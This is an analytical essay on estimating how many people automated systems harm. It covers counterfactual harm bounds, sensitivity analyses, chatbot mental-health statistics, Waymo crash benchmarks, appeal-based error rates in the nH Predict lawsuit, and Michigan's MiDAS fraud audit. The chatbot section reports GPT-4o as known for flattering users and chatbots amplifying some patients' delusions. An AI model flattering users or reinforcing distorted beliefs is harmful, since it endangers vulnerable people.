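Some statisticians reject counting people by what would have happened to each of them otherwise. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call using this approach to choose treatments "dangerously misguided". In one of their examples, 49% of patients recover with a treatment and 21% without it. The share who would recover only without the treatment could be anywhere from 0 to 21%. Dawid and Senn would still treat everyone, because no other rule based on the same information leads to more recoveries. They also doubt that there is a fact about how a patient would have fared under the other treatment, unless the world is fully deterministic.

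Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, add that no patient learns whether the treatment harmed them in this sense, so nobody can check directly whether a policy has reduced such harm. If the outcome is death, a policy that gives up some average benefit to avoid such harm will generally lead to more deaths.

Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl replied with an example in which a drug saves many men on average, yet data on the men's choices show that it kills 21% who would otherwise have lived. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, answered that ordinary averages also show this harm. Among men who would not have chosen the drug, it raised the death rate by 70 percentage points. They proved that, with data on people's choices, the lower limit on the share harmed is above zero exactly when the treatment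 does more harm than good on average, either among those who would have chosen it or among those who would not.

The city's lower limit of 9,000 is likewise the net harm among tenants over 45, which a trial can verify without assuming anything about unobservable outcomes. The objection therefore applies only to the part of the interval above 9,000.

Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, defend giving extra weight to harm. Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil had argued that such weighting can lead someone to prefer Russian roulette with a six-chamber gun over a seven-chamber one. Koch and colleagues apply the same numbers to a judge who can demand cash bail, which raises the share of defendants who avoid another arrest from 83% to 86%. If the two outcomes are independent for each defendant, bail prevents a new arrest for 14%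 and causes one for 12%. A judge might reasonably care more about the second group, because the state caused their harm. Koch and colleagues prove that such preferences satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, provided the options are described by what would happen under every decision and not only by what does happen.

This answers the charge of incoherence but is not evidence of how many people a decision harms. The 12% figure depends on assuming independence, which no trial can test. Bail might just as well cause no arrests and prevent 2.4%.

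*Safe Individualized Treatment Rules with Controllable Harm Rates* (2025) tested rules for deciding which patients should receive right heart catheterisation, with a cap of 2% on the share harmed. Rules based on average effects exceeded the cap, while the most cautious rules reduced harm substantially but gave the procedure to far fewer patients.

Dawid and Senn have a strong case when the decision is about future patients. Counting past victims is a different task, because a younger tenant's good luck doesn't help an older one who fell behind. Dawid and Senn's doubts about unobservable outcomes still apply to the count, but they apply less to its early steps, because both accept that the two outcomes can be known in a deterministic system that we fully understand. A scoring program is close to such a system.

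### Outcomes that are partly random

*Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Watson and Beckers, 2026) extends the bounds to outcomes that remain random even when every cause is known. Each person then has one risk with the exposure and another without it, and chance decides the outcome separately in each case. Without further assumptions, the bounds are the same as Tian and Pearl's. But randomness makes new assumptions possible, such as the assumption that nobody's outcome is certain. If every tenant had at least a 1% chance of falling behind and at least a 1% chance of keeping up under either model, the city's interval of 9,000 to 12,000 would narrow to about 9,800 to 11,800.

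Counting everyone who had a bad outcome with a fault but would have had a good one without it can overstate the harm when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a fault raises everyone's risk from 10% to 10.01%, and each person's outcomes with and without it are independent random draws. About 9,000 in 100,000 people would then count as harmed, although the fault adds only 10 cases. Nearly all of the 9,000 would owe their bad outcome to chance. For a chatbot whose answers vary from run to run, it is more sensible to add up the increases in each user's risk, which here gives 10.

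## What can be said when the normal rate of harm is unknown?

CBS could estimate what would have happened to the wronged Dutch families because it had records on 1.26 million other benefit recipients. Often there is no such comparison group. Suppose 600 of the one million people who used a chatbot last year had a mental health crisis, and the company wants to know how many of those crises the chatbot caused. It needs the normal rate, meaning the rate at which the same people would have had crises without the chatbot, but three plausible sources give different rates.

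| Normal rate per million | Excess cases | Share of the 600 crises |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 200 | 33% |
| 550 | 50 | 8% |
| 650 | None (50 fewer than expected) | 0% |

The count is most fragile when the observed and normal rates are close, because the excess is then a small difference between two large numbers. With RR as the ratio of the observed rate to the normal one,

percentage error in the excess = percentage error in the normal rate / (RR − 1)

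A 5% error in estimating the normal rate changes the excess by 10% if the true rate is 400, but by 55% if it is 550. Data on more users would reduce only the uncertainty that comes from chance. Chance alone can move a count of 600 by about 48 in either direction, which is almost as large as the excess of 50 left by a normal rate of 550. With 100 million users, chance would hardly matter, but the company would still not know whether to subtract 400 per million or 650.

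Sensitivity analysis recomputes the estimate under a range of assumptions that the data cannot confirm or rule out. The four tools below differ mainly in which assumption they vary.

### The tipping point

The simplest method is to find the normal rate at which the excess would be zero. Here that is the observed rate, 600 per million, so the company learns nothing new from it. It becomes useful once an analyst turns it into a checkable claim about the users.

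Say the 400 per million is the rate among non-users, 5% of whom have a serious mental illness that makes a crisis ten times as likely. The rate is then about 276 per million for people without the illness and 2,760 for people with it. If a share s of the chatbot's users have the illness, their normal rate is

276 × (1 + 9s)

If 13% of users are seriously ill instead of 5%, the expected number rises to 600 and the excess of 200 disappears. A survey of users could measure the actual share.

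A tipping point does not show how likely the truth is to lie beyond it. Tipping-point analyses also usually vary one trait at a time, whereas users may be younger, lonelier and more often ill than non-users.

### Rosenbaum's bounds

Even if the company can match each user with a similar non-user, hidden bias may remain, because two people who look alike in the records may have differed in how likely they were to use the chatbot. The statistician Paul Rosenbaum limits this bias with a number Γ (gamma), the largest factor by which two matched people's odds of using the chatbot may differ. Γ = 1 means there is no hidden bias.

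Suppose the matched non-users had 400 crises, and in no pair did both people have one. The analysis then goes as follows.

1. Keep the 1,000 pairs in which one person had a crisis. In 600 of them it was the user.
2. Work out how often it would have been the user if the chatbot had no effect. Without hidden bias the answer is half the time. With hidden bias it could be as often as p = Γ/(1 + Γ).
3. Test whether 600 out of 1,000 is too many to be chance even at that rate.
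4. Raise Γ until the answer changes. *Sharpening the Rosenbaum Sensitivity Bounds to Address Concerns About Interactions* (2020) calls this point the "sensitivity value".

Here the sensitivity value is about 1.35. If one person in a pair had a 50% chance of being the user, a 57% chance for the other would be enough to overturn the conclusion. Real studies can be equally fragile. *Complex Discontinuity Designs Using Covariates* (2020) examined whether Chilean pupils who repeat a grade are less likely to repeat another later, and its conclusion holds up to a Γ of 1.34.

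Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Using Case Description Information to Reduce Sensitivity to Bias*, show how to get a count as well as a yes or no. Their study design starts from people who are ill, but the same formula works for these pairs. Let b be the 600 pairs in which the user had the crisis and c the 400 in which the non-user did. The analyst supposes that the chatbot caused a of the 600, removes them, and tests the rest:

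z = [(b − a) − (b + c − a) × p] / √[(b + c − a) × p × (1 − p)]

For that Γ, the 95% lower confidence bound on the number of caused crises is the smallest a that brings z below 1.645. The central estimate under the worst bias is b − Γ × c.

| Γ | Central estimate under the worst bias | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 153 |
| 1.2 | 120 | 65 |
| 1.35 | 60 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0 |

The calculation assumes monotonicity, which is doubtful for a chatbot that may have talked some people out of a crisis. The true Γ also can't be determined from the data. And the bounds allow for the worst possible bias in every pair at once. *Sensitivity Analysis for Quantiles of Hidden Biases in Matched Observational Studies* (2023) describes this as unduly pessimistic when only a few pairs are badly matched, and offers a version that limits the bias in most pairs but not in the rest.

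Chen and colleagues reduce sensitivity to bias by distinguishing between types of case. Alcohol may promote breast cancer partly through hormones, which would affect only hormone-sensitive tumours, so they test those tumours and the others separately and then combine the results. An analyst who suspects that a chatbot agrees with delusional ideas could likewise separate delusions from other crises. But exposure can change the type of case. A man who would have become psychotic anyway might have delusions about a chatbot instead of about his neighbours. Chen and colleagues add a second sensitivity parameter to account for this.

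### The E-value and its critics

VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, describe a hidden trait by two risk ratios. RR_UD measures how much the trait raises the risk of the bad outcome, and RR_EU how much more common it is among the exposed. The most that such a trait can inflate the observed risk ratio is the factor

B = RR_UD × RR_EU / (RR_UD + RR_EU − 1)

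In their example, infants fed only formula were 3.9 times as likely to die of respiratory infections as infants fed only breast milk, but the researchers had not allowed for smoking. If smoking made such deaths four times as likely and was twice as common among the mothers who used formula, B would be 1.6. The true risk ratio would then be at least 3.9/1.6, or about 2.4.

The E-value is the size both ratios must have, if they are equal, for B to cancel the whole association. Solving E²/(2E − 1) = RR gives

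E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For the chatbot, RR is 1.5 and the E-value is 2.37. A hidden trait that multiplies the risk of a crisis by 2.37 and is 2.37 times as common among users could explain all 200 excess cases. If one ratio is larger, the other can be smaller, so a trait that raises the risk tenfold need only be 1.6 times as common. VanderWeele and Ding recommend also giving the E-value for the end of the confidence interval nearest to no effect. That E-value is about 1.97 here.

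An E-value of 2.37 is more reassuring for some outcomes than for others. *Technical Considerations in the Use of the E-Value* (VanderWeele, Ding and Mathur, 2019) points out that some known risk factors are associated with a five- or even tenfold higher risk of suicide, so an E-value of 2 is weaker evidence for suicide than for deaths from all causes. The E-value also covers only confounding. It doesn't account for one group's crises being better recorded than the other's, and it can't establish that a chatbot is harmless.

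It can also be too cautious, because B is a worst case. In the tipping-point example, the serious illness had to be 2.6 times as common among users, rather than 1.6 times, because an illness that affects 5% of non-users is too rare to have as large an effect as the formula allows.

Critics have argued that both high and low E-values can mislead. John Ioannidis and colleagues argued that a high E-value offers little assurance, because dozens of weak hidden traits could together have a large effect. Their paper *Limitations and misinterpretations of E-values for sensitivity analyses of observational studies* warns in its abstract that automatic calculation may give researchers "an excuse not to think seriously about confounding". Sander Greenland worried that a low E-value may discredit a sound study, since hidden traits often overlap with traits the analyst has already adjusted for, such as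 age and sex. The critics agree that the E-value is only a transformation of the observed risk ratio and contains no information about the actual confounders.

Sjölander and Greenland (2022), in *Are E-values too optimistic or too pessimistic?*, tested both worries using data on anti-inflammatory painkillers and later psychiatric diagnoses in 288,253 Swedish cancer patients. They treated 14 recorded traits as the only confounders and then hid them all, which raised the risk ratio from 1.15 to 1.24, a bias of only 7%. The E-value was 1.79, while the two ratios were actually 9.9 and 261. Someone who knew those two values and compared them with 1.79 might have dismissed the whole association, although more than half of it was real in the simulation. The values were so large because they compare the most extreme combinations of all 14 traits.

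VanderWeele and colleagues had answered part of this in 2019. They agree that several hidden traits together can produce very large ratios, but argue that nobody should use a study to estimate the effect if it lacks data on several strong confounders. An analyst who accepts a bias of a few per cent may also replace the full set of traits with a coarser one that has much smaller ratios. They concede that the E-value is a transformation of the risk ratio, but defend it as easier to interpret.

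Selective use is another problem. In *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, VanderWeele and Mathur (2020) responded to a review of 87 papers that used the measure, 33 of which gave no E-value for the confidence interval. They accept that researchers probably report E-values more often when the values are large, but note that 52 of 69 comparison papers from the same journals did not discuss unmeasured confounding. They advise researchers to name the suspected traits and compare the E-value with the traits' known strength. This is sensible, but an analyst who knows that much can put the real numbers into the formula for B and hardly needs the E-value.

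### Simulating the normal rate

*Core concepts in pharmacoepidemiology* (Brown et al., 2024) distinguishes bounds from methods, such as simulation, that calculate how an estimate would change under stated assumptions. *Good practices for quantitative bias analysis*, by Lash, Fox and colleagues, gives guidelines for a family of techniques that includes simulation.

The analyst first decides which normal rates are plausible and how likely each one is, preferably from earlier studies of similar people. A computer then draws one of these rates at random, subtracts the cases expected at that rate from the observed cases, and repeats this many thousands of times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the excess is. The results below use three sets of assumptions for the 600 crises and ignore chance variation in that number.

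| Assumed normal rate per million | Median excess | Share of draws with an excess |
|---|---|---|
| Anything from 400 to 650, equally likely | 75 | 80% |
| From 400 to 650, with 550 most likely | 63 | 90% |
| Anything from 300 to 900, equally likely | 0 | 50% |

Unlike a worst-case bound, a simulation gives a best guess and can combine several sources of error. But the 80% and the 90% come from the same observed data and differ only in what the analyst assumed, so a company that wants a low number can get one by choosing a high range. The analyst should settle the range and the reasons for it before looking at the result, and report both.

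### OpenAI's shares of users in distress

The best-known figures on chatbots and mental health crises come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 27, 2025). It estimates that in a given week 0.07% of ChatGPT's users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. That is 700, 1,500 and 1,500 per million weekly users, but the groups overlap, so the figures can't be added.

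OpenAI wrote detailed definitions of such conversations, reviewed them with outside clinicians, and estimated how common the conversations were in real traffic. They are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the result a great deal, and OpenAI warned that its estimates might "change materially". It also said that a system that catches most of the real cases will flag some false ones.

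An invented example shows how much this could matter. If 500 users in a million really show signs of psychosis or mania, and the system detects 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.03% of everyone else, it would flag 400 real cases and about 300 false ones. That is 700 users, or 0.07% of the total. About three in seven of the flagged users would be false positives, even though the system correctly classified 99.97% of unaffected users. OpenAI did not give the corresponding rates for its own system.

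The figure of 700 per million is an observed rate, and without a normal rate to subtract, we can't use it to work out how many people the model harmed. Even a perfect detector would find many people who would have been ill without ChatGPT, and some who may have got useful help from it. Signs in a conversation are also not a diagnosis, and we can't tell from a weekly share how many people are new each week.

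OpenAI's figures on the model's answers do not provide the normal rate of harm. OpenAI estimated that an update had cut the rate of responses that fell short of its standards by 65% in both the psychosis and suicide categories, but did not give the rate before the update. In a test of difficult mental health conversations, the share of acceptable answers rose from 27% to 92%. OpenAI chose those conversations because models tend to fail on them, so the failure rate in the test does not apply to ordinary use. Clinicians who rated answers agreed only 71% to 77% of the time, so even the number of bad answers would be uncertain.

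A company could measure a normal rate by giving a changed model to a randomly chosen group of users and comparing them with the rest. It would also have to track what happened to people outside the chat, because a model that only made users less willing to mention suicide would reduce flagged conversations without making anyone safer.

### Clinical records and surveys

Clinical records come closer to showing actual harm. Researchers in Denmark searched psychiatric notes from the Central Denmark Region for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty misspellings. According to PsyPost's *AI and mental health*, the notes covered nearly 54,000 patients treated between September 2022 and June 2025. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that chatbot use seemed to have made the illness worse in 38 of these patients, most often through delusions, suicidal thoughts or eating disorders.

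That is 0.07% of the patients, and it matches OpenAI's figure for psychosis and mania only by coincidence. Reiter (2026), in *AI in Healthcare*, gives the population as 1.5 million people, roughly the number of residents the service covers. Using residents as the denominator reduces the rate to about 27 per million. The right denominator would be the number of patients who used chatbots, but the notes do not reliably record chatbot use.

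The study has no comparison group either. Patients with severe mental illness often get worse, and the 38 cases do not show how often the same patients would have worsened without a chatbot. The number of notes describing such harm rose over time, but Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the research, told Healthcare in Europe that part of the rise was probably due to greater awareness among staff. He also thinks the records show only "the tip of the iceberg".

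*Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* has comparison groups, but they don't provide a normal rate of harm. The researchers searched Vanderbilt University Medical Center records up to April 2026 and found 73 patients with psychosis whose notes mentioned AI. They rated 28 as having "AI psychosis". Another 17 had neutral interactions with AI, and 28 had delusions about AI but no documented conversations with it. In the "AI psychosis" group, 61% were having their first psychotic episode, a significantly larger share than in the others.

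All 73 patients were psychotic, so the comparison can show how the groups differ but not whether chatbots make psychosis more common. Age may explain some of the difference. Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis* cites RAND data showing that 22% of Americans aged 18 to 21 use generative AI for mental health advice, compared with 13% of those aged 12 to 21, and 18 to 21 are also the peak years for psychosis to begin. Most of the 28 cases date from after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for flattering its users. The timing could reflect harm from the model, but also growing use of chatbots and more doctors asking about them. In 64% of the cases, the raters judged that AI had mostly amplified distorted ideas. If those patients would have been psychotic anyway, a count of excess cases of psychosis would not include them, even if the chatbot made their illness much worse.

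Clinicians' accounts are even harder to turn into a rate. The *New York Times* heard from more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists, most of whom described negative experiences. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* mentions a forensic psychiatrist who found that chatbots had intensified the delusions of two of about 30 people she evaluated for violent felony charges. Nobody knows how many of the 30 would have committed the same acts without a chatbot. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of such evidence, concludes that the evidence cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

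A survey from November 2026 helps with the sensitivity analysis, though it did not measure harm. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports that nearly a third of adults who use generative AI have used it for help with their mental health, as have almost half of the users in severe distress. If we round these to a third and a half, severe distress is about twice as common among users who seek such help from AI as among those who do not. Suppose that severe distress makes a crisis five to ten times as likely. The formula for B then gives 1.7 to 1.8, so users who seek this help could have up to 1.8 times the crisis rate of other users even if the chatbot had no effect. A risk ratio of 1.5 would therefore be very weak evidence of harm, but one of 4 would be hard to explain by distress alone. The survey can't show whether the distress came before the chatbot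 use, though, and if chatbots caused some of the distress, adjusting for it would remove part of the harm from the estimate.

Comparing patients' chat logs with their treatment records should help to establish whether delusions appeared before or after the long conversations. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco and Stanford plan to do this, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*.

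### Self-driving cars and the human crash rate

For self-driving cars, the normal rate is much easier to estimate because police record human drivers' crashes and public agencies estimate how far people drive. The most data comes from Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several US cities. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, whoever was at fault, compared with a benchmark of 3.77 for human drivers.

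To make the two rates comparable, Waymo counts only human drivers' crashes in passenger vehicles on the types of road its own cars use, leaving out freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also corrects for unreported crashes. Waymo has to report any crash in which someone alleges an injury, but the US road safety agency estimates that the police never hear of 32% of human drivers' injury crashes, so Waymo divides the police-reported rate by 0.68.

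The size of that correction is uncertain because it is a national estimate with no simple margin of error, and Waymo acknowledges that reporting may differ between cities. But the effect of removing it is easy to calculate. The table also applies the benchmark for Phoenix, the lowest of the five areas, to every mile, which is deliberately unfair to Waymo. Waymo's cars had about 182 injury crashes.

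| Human benchmark | Crashes per million miles | Expected crashes | Fewer with Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's own | 3.77 | 1,023 | 841 (82%) |
| Without the correction | 2.56 | 696 | 514 (74%) |
| Phoenix everywhere | 1.95 | 529 | 347 (66%) |
| Phoenix everywhere, without the correction | 1.33 | 360 | 178 (49%) |

The estimates of crashes avoided vary almost fivefold, so 841 should not be quoted as exact, but all of them are above zero. The difference would vanish only if Waymo's benchmark were 5.6 times too high, whereas in the chatbot example a normal rate of 400 needed to be only 1.5 times too low. The reduction is also 82% for crashes in which an airbag inflates, which is a useful check because Waymo does not correct that benchmark for unreported crashes.

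Insurance claims don't depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries than among all drivers. Some of that could have been because Waymo's cars were newer, so the researchers also compared them with recent human-driven cars that have modern safety systems and found reductions of 86% and 90%.

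An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, found a smaller difference. Over roughly 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, a reduction of 68%, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identified Austin as an exception. Waymo's figures for Austin show 84% fewer injury crashes, but they cover a different outcome and a longer period, so both results may be correct.

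Since then, critics have disputed how widely the benchmark applies more than whether Waymo beats it. Quartz (2026) reported analysts' objection that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, so the comparison does not show how they would do elsewhere. Washington (2026), in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*, reported that the IIHS itself considers the data promising but narrow, and that NAMIC, an insurers' association, wants credible data on the frequency, severity, causes and repair costs of claims before its members price automated miles differently. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objected that data on driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers.

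Even this comparison can mislead if the definitions don't match. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divides incidents in a public database by the miles that self-driving cars drove in California. It gets 1.67 incidents per million miles, compared with about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers. These rates are hard to compare because, as the paper warns, the database includes near misses and software anomalies, and some of its incidents happened outside California. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) tries stricter and looser definitions for both self-driving cars and human drivers, because it is uncertain which crashes the police would have recorded. It compares the mix of crash types instead of the rate per mile.

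Waymo's figure of 841 is a net reduction in harm, so it does not show how many of the people hurt in the 182 injury crashes would have avoided injury if a human had been driving.

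## How many harmed people never appear in the records?

In the chatbot example, the company knew that 600 users had had a crisis and was unsure only how many to subtract. Often the observed number is also incomplete, because it comes from complaints, appeals or press reports, and many harmed people never complain, appeal or appear in the press. The share of harmed people who are found and recorded is called ascertainment.

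A harmed person appears in an organisation's complaint file only if she notices a loss, connects it with the organisation and complains in time, and somebody then files the complaint under the right cause. If half of the people who reach each of these four steps get past it, about 6% end up in the file. When the fault is in a model, people tend to drop out at the first two steps, because an applicant with a wrong credit score sees a refusal or an interest rate, not the score she should have had. Even fewer harmed people appear in court records, because few will sue over a small loss. People whom the fault did not harm also complain, so a complaint count is not a safe minimum until somebody has checked the complaints.

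### What appeals can show

Suppose a model refuses 100,000 applications, and applicants appeal 200 of the refusals and win 180 times. If every appeal was decided correctly, 180 refusals were wrong and 20 were right. Nobody has examined the other 99,800, so the number of wrongful refusals could be anywhere from 180 to 99,980. The appeals therefore don't justify reporting either 180 wrongful refusals or 90,000, which is the result of applying the 90% reversal rate to all the refusals.

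The reversal rate depends on who appeals as well as on how often the model is wrong:

odds that an appealed refusal was wrong = odds that any refusal was wrong × (appeal rate of the wrongly refused / appeal rate of the rightly refused)

Here the odds that an appealed refusal was wrong are 180 to 20, or 9 to 1. If wrongly and rightly refused people appeal equally often, 90% of all refusals were wrong. If the wrongly refused are 51 times as likely to appeal as the rightly refused, only 15% were. People who know that they meet the criteria have more reason to appeal, which pushes the reversal rate above the true error rate. But if the model mostly harms people who are too ill or too poor to appeal, the reversal rate may be below the true error rate.

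A random audit avoids this problem because the auditor, not the applicant, chooses the cases. If reviewers draw 400 of the refusals at random and find 60 wrong, the error rate is 15%, with a 95% margin of

1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 / 400) ≈ 0.035

The number of wrongful refusals is therefore about 11,500 to 18,500. At the central estimate of 15,000, the appeals had found 1.2% of them.

### The "90% error rate" of nH Predict

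The best-known figure of this kind is the 90% error rate alleged in a lawsuit against UnitedHealth, a large US health insurer. Its subsidiary naviHealth developed nH Predict, a model that predicts how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital by comparing the patient with a database of six million others. The plaintiffs had Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run as an alternative to Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans. Their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that UnitedHealth used the model in place of doctors to cut off care, and that it knew of the error rate.

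The complaint against UnitedHealth alleges, "upon information and belief", that more than 90% of denials are reversed in internal appeals or before administrative judges. When the figure circulated again on social media in September, Potter (2026) explained in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* that it describes only denials that patients challenged. UnitedHealth Group denied the allegation in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) and added that the figure seemed to relate to market-wide data, including other insurers' plans.

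The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, but that figure comes from a study of a different market, the plans that people buy under the Affordable Care Act. If both of the complaint's figures were right, they would match the invented example, and between 0.18% and 99.98% of the denials would be wrong. In Medicare Advantage, according to Potter, insurers denied 3.2 million requests in 2023, patients appealed about 12% of these denials, and insurers overturned more than 80% of those. If the reversals were correct, between roughly 307,000 and 3.1 million of the denials were wrong.

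HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (June 2026), from the inspector general of the US health department, has figures closer to the case. It covers requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities, which provide short-term nursing and therapy, at 19 insurers in June 2024. The insurers denied 12% of requests. Patients and their providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers overturned 95% of those. For every 1,000 denials, patients and providers appealed 180 and won 171, so between 171 and 991 were wrong, depending on the 820 that nobody appealed. HHS OIG concluded that "some" enrollees had been denied necessary care, which is all that the appeal figures can show.

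NaviHealth handled half of all these requests and denied 14% of them, and insurers overturned 97% of its appealed denials. UnitedHealth overturned 99.7% of its own appealed denials, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. These rates are higher than the one in the complaint, but they don't prove the complaint right. They concern admissions, whereas many of the plaintiffs lost coverage in the middle of a stay, and the summary of the inspector general's findings does not mention nH Predict. A wrongful denial by naviHealth also would not count as harm from the model if naviHealth's staff would have issued the same denial without the model.

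Reversal rates also vary widely between types of care. HHS OIG's companion report, *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, gives a rate of 36% for long-term care hospitals. The hospital association AHA reported 43% for inpatient rehabilitation. Becker's reports that naviHealth's denial rates for these two types of care were 73% and 68%, far above its rate for nursing facilities. But UnitedHealth has submitted evidence in the lawsuit that naviHealth does not use nH Predict for either type, so the model can't explain these denials.

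### A reversal is not the same as an error

The bounds above assume that every appeal was decided correctly. An insurer may give in because the patient sent better documents, or because paying is cheaper than arguing. The plaintiffs themselves allege that UnitedHealth usually defaults or agrees to pay when a case reaches an administrative judge. If so, some of the reversals behind the 90% were concessions, which are weak evidence of whether the denials were wrong.

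A patient who loses an appeal may also have been right. Gene Lokken, the 91-year-old the case is named after, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to the *First Amended Class Action Complaint*, UnitedHealth stopped paying for his nursing care after 19 days, his appeals failed, and his family paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died a year later. The bounds would count his denial as correct, which his estate disputes.

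Appeal figures count decisions, and one person can receive several. Another plaintiff, Glennette Kell, says that she won her first appeal a day after receiving a second denial, and later lost an appeal against a further denial. After another operation that November, her doctor referred her to a nursing facility again, but she went home because she expected UnitedHealth to refuse coverage. If her account is right, UnitedHealth issued no denial for that last loss of care, so even a perfect audit of denials would miss it. Darlene Buckner won her appeal in a day, so the records would show a corrected mistake, but the hospital had already discharged her. She needed a new referral, and she alleges that her condition got worse while she waited.

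### Where the lawsuit stands

The plaintiffs sued in November 2023. The court dismissed most of their claims but let two proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith, because UnitedHealth's plan documents had promised decisions by clinical staff and physicians. The magistrate judge's *Order* (2026), issued on March 9 in the US District Court for the District of Minnesota, required UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works and how the company used it. UnitedHealth disputes that the model makes coverage decisions, and the judge left that question open. She also ruled that the company need not produce the model's source code, rules or data, so the plaintiffs can't re-score past cases themselves.

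No court has found that the model has a 90% error rate, or any other error rate. Georgetown Law, which tracks the case, listed no ruling on class certification by October 12, 2026, so the lawsuit formally covers only the named plaintiffs so far. In May, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the plaintiffs until December 31 to ask for certification and set a trial-ready date in December 2027. These dates may have changed, because on September 1 the US District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) gave the plaintiffs' experts another month and told both sides to propose new dates for the other deadlines.

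### Random audits

An audit of nH Predict would need independent doctors to review a random sample of denials. The inspector general did a similar review of Medicare Advantage as a whole in 2022. According to the physical therapists' association (APTA, 2022), expert reviewers examined 250 denied requests for prior authorisation and 250 denied payments from 15 of the largest insurers. They found that insurers had wrongly denied 13% of the requests and 18% of the payments. If we treat the requests as a simple random sample, the margin of error for the 13% figure is about 4 percentage points either way.

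The 13% error rate is far below the reversal rates of 80% to 97%, as expected if patients mostly appeal the denials that look wrong. But it is an average over all types of care, and APTA noted that errors were especially common for some types, including stays in post-acute facilities. Assuming the reversals were correct, the 2024 appeals alone imply an error rate of at least 17% for admissions to nursing facilities. Applying the 13% to naviHealth's denials would therefore be a mistake.

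Auditors often sample some groups more heavily than others, and then have to weight the results. Suppose 10,000 of the 100,000 refusals in the invented example were close to the model's cut-off. The auditors draw 200 of these and find 100 wrong, then draw 200 of the other 90,000 and find 20 wrong. The weighted estimate is 5,000 + 9,000 = 14,000 wrongful refusals. Pooling the samples without weighting would give 120 wrong out of 400, or an estimate of 30,000.

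Reviewers make mistakes too. Suppose they recognise 90% of wrongful refusals but also mislabel 5% of correct refusals as wrongful. If e is the true error rate, they will label 0.9e + 0.05(1 − e) of the sample wrongful. Setting this equal to the observed 15% gives e = 11.8%, so the best estimate falls from 15,000 to about 11,800. The auditors can measure their error rates by having a second panel review some of the cases without seeing the first verdict.

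Small samples often miss rare harms. An audit of 400 that finds no errors is compatible with an error rate of about 0.75%, or 750 people in 100,000. An audit that does find errors identifies only people in the sample. The audit in the first example would identify 60 people and leave about 14,900 others unidentified.

### Reviewing every case: Michigan's MiDAS

Identifying everyone who was harmed requires a review of every case. Michigan eventually did one after its unemployment agency had accused tens of thousands of people of fraud. The agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The software looked for discrepancies in claims and sent questionnaires, often to online accounts that former claimants no longer checked. If someone did not answer within ten days, the system could find them guilty of fraud without any human involvement. The penalty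 was up to four times the disputed benefits. People who did not know they had been accused could hardly appeal in time, so appeals would have been a particularly bad measure of the error rate.

The agency first re-examined 22,427 determinations that the software had made alone, and reported at the end of 2016 that 20,965 of them, or 93%, were wrong. After settling a federal lawsuit in 2017, it extended the review to fraud determinations from October 2013 to August 2015. Robert Charette reported the results in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum in January 2018. The last column below is the product of his figures.

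| Who made the determination | Determinations | Share wrong | Number wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% | about 34,200 |
| Software with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% | about 9,900 |
| All | 62,784 | 70% | about 44,100 |

The 93% and 85% are error rates for the software alone, calculated on different sets of cases. If the first 22,427 cases were part of the 40,195, about 74% of the remaining ones were wrong. Applying the 93% to all 40,195 would then have overstated the number of wrongful determinations by about 3,400. The first review was large, but this error was still possible because its cases were not a random sample.

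The table shows that staff took part in nearly 10,000 of the wrongful determinations, so human involvement did not guarantee accuracy. The human step may have helped, but the table does not establish that it cut the error rate by half. The agency did not assign cases to staff at random, and the cases that staff handled may have been easier to judge or more likely to involve real fraud.

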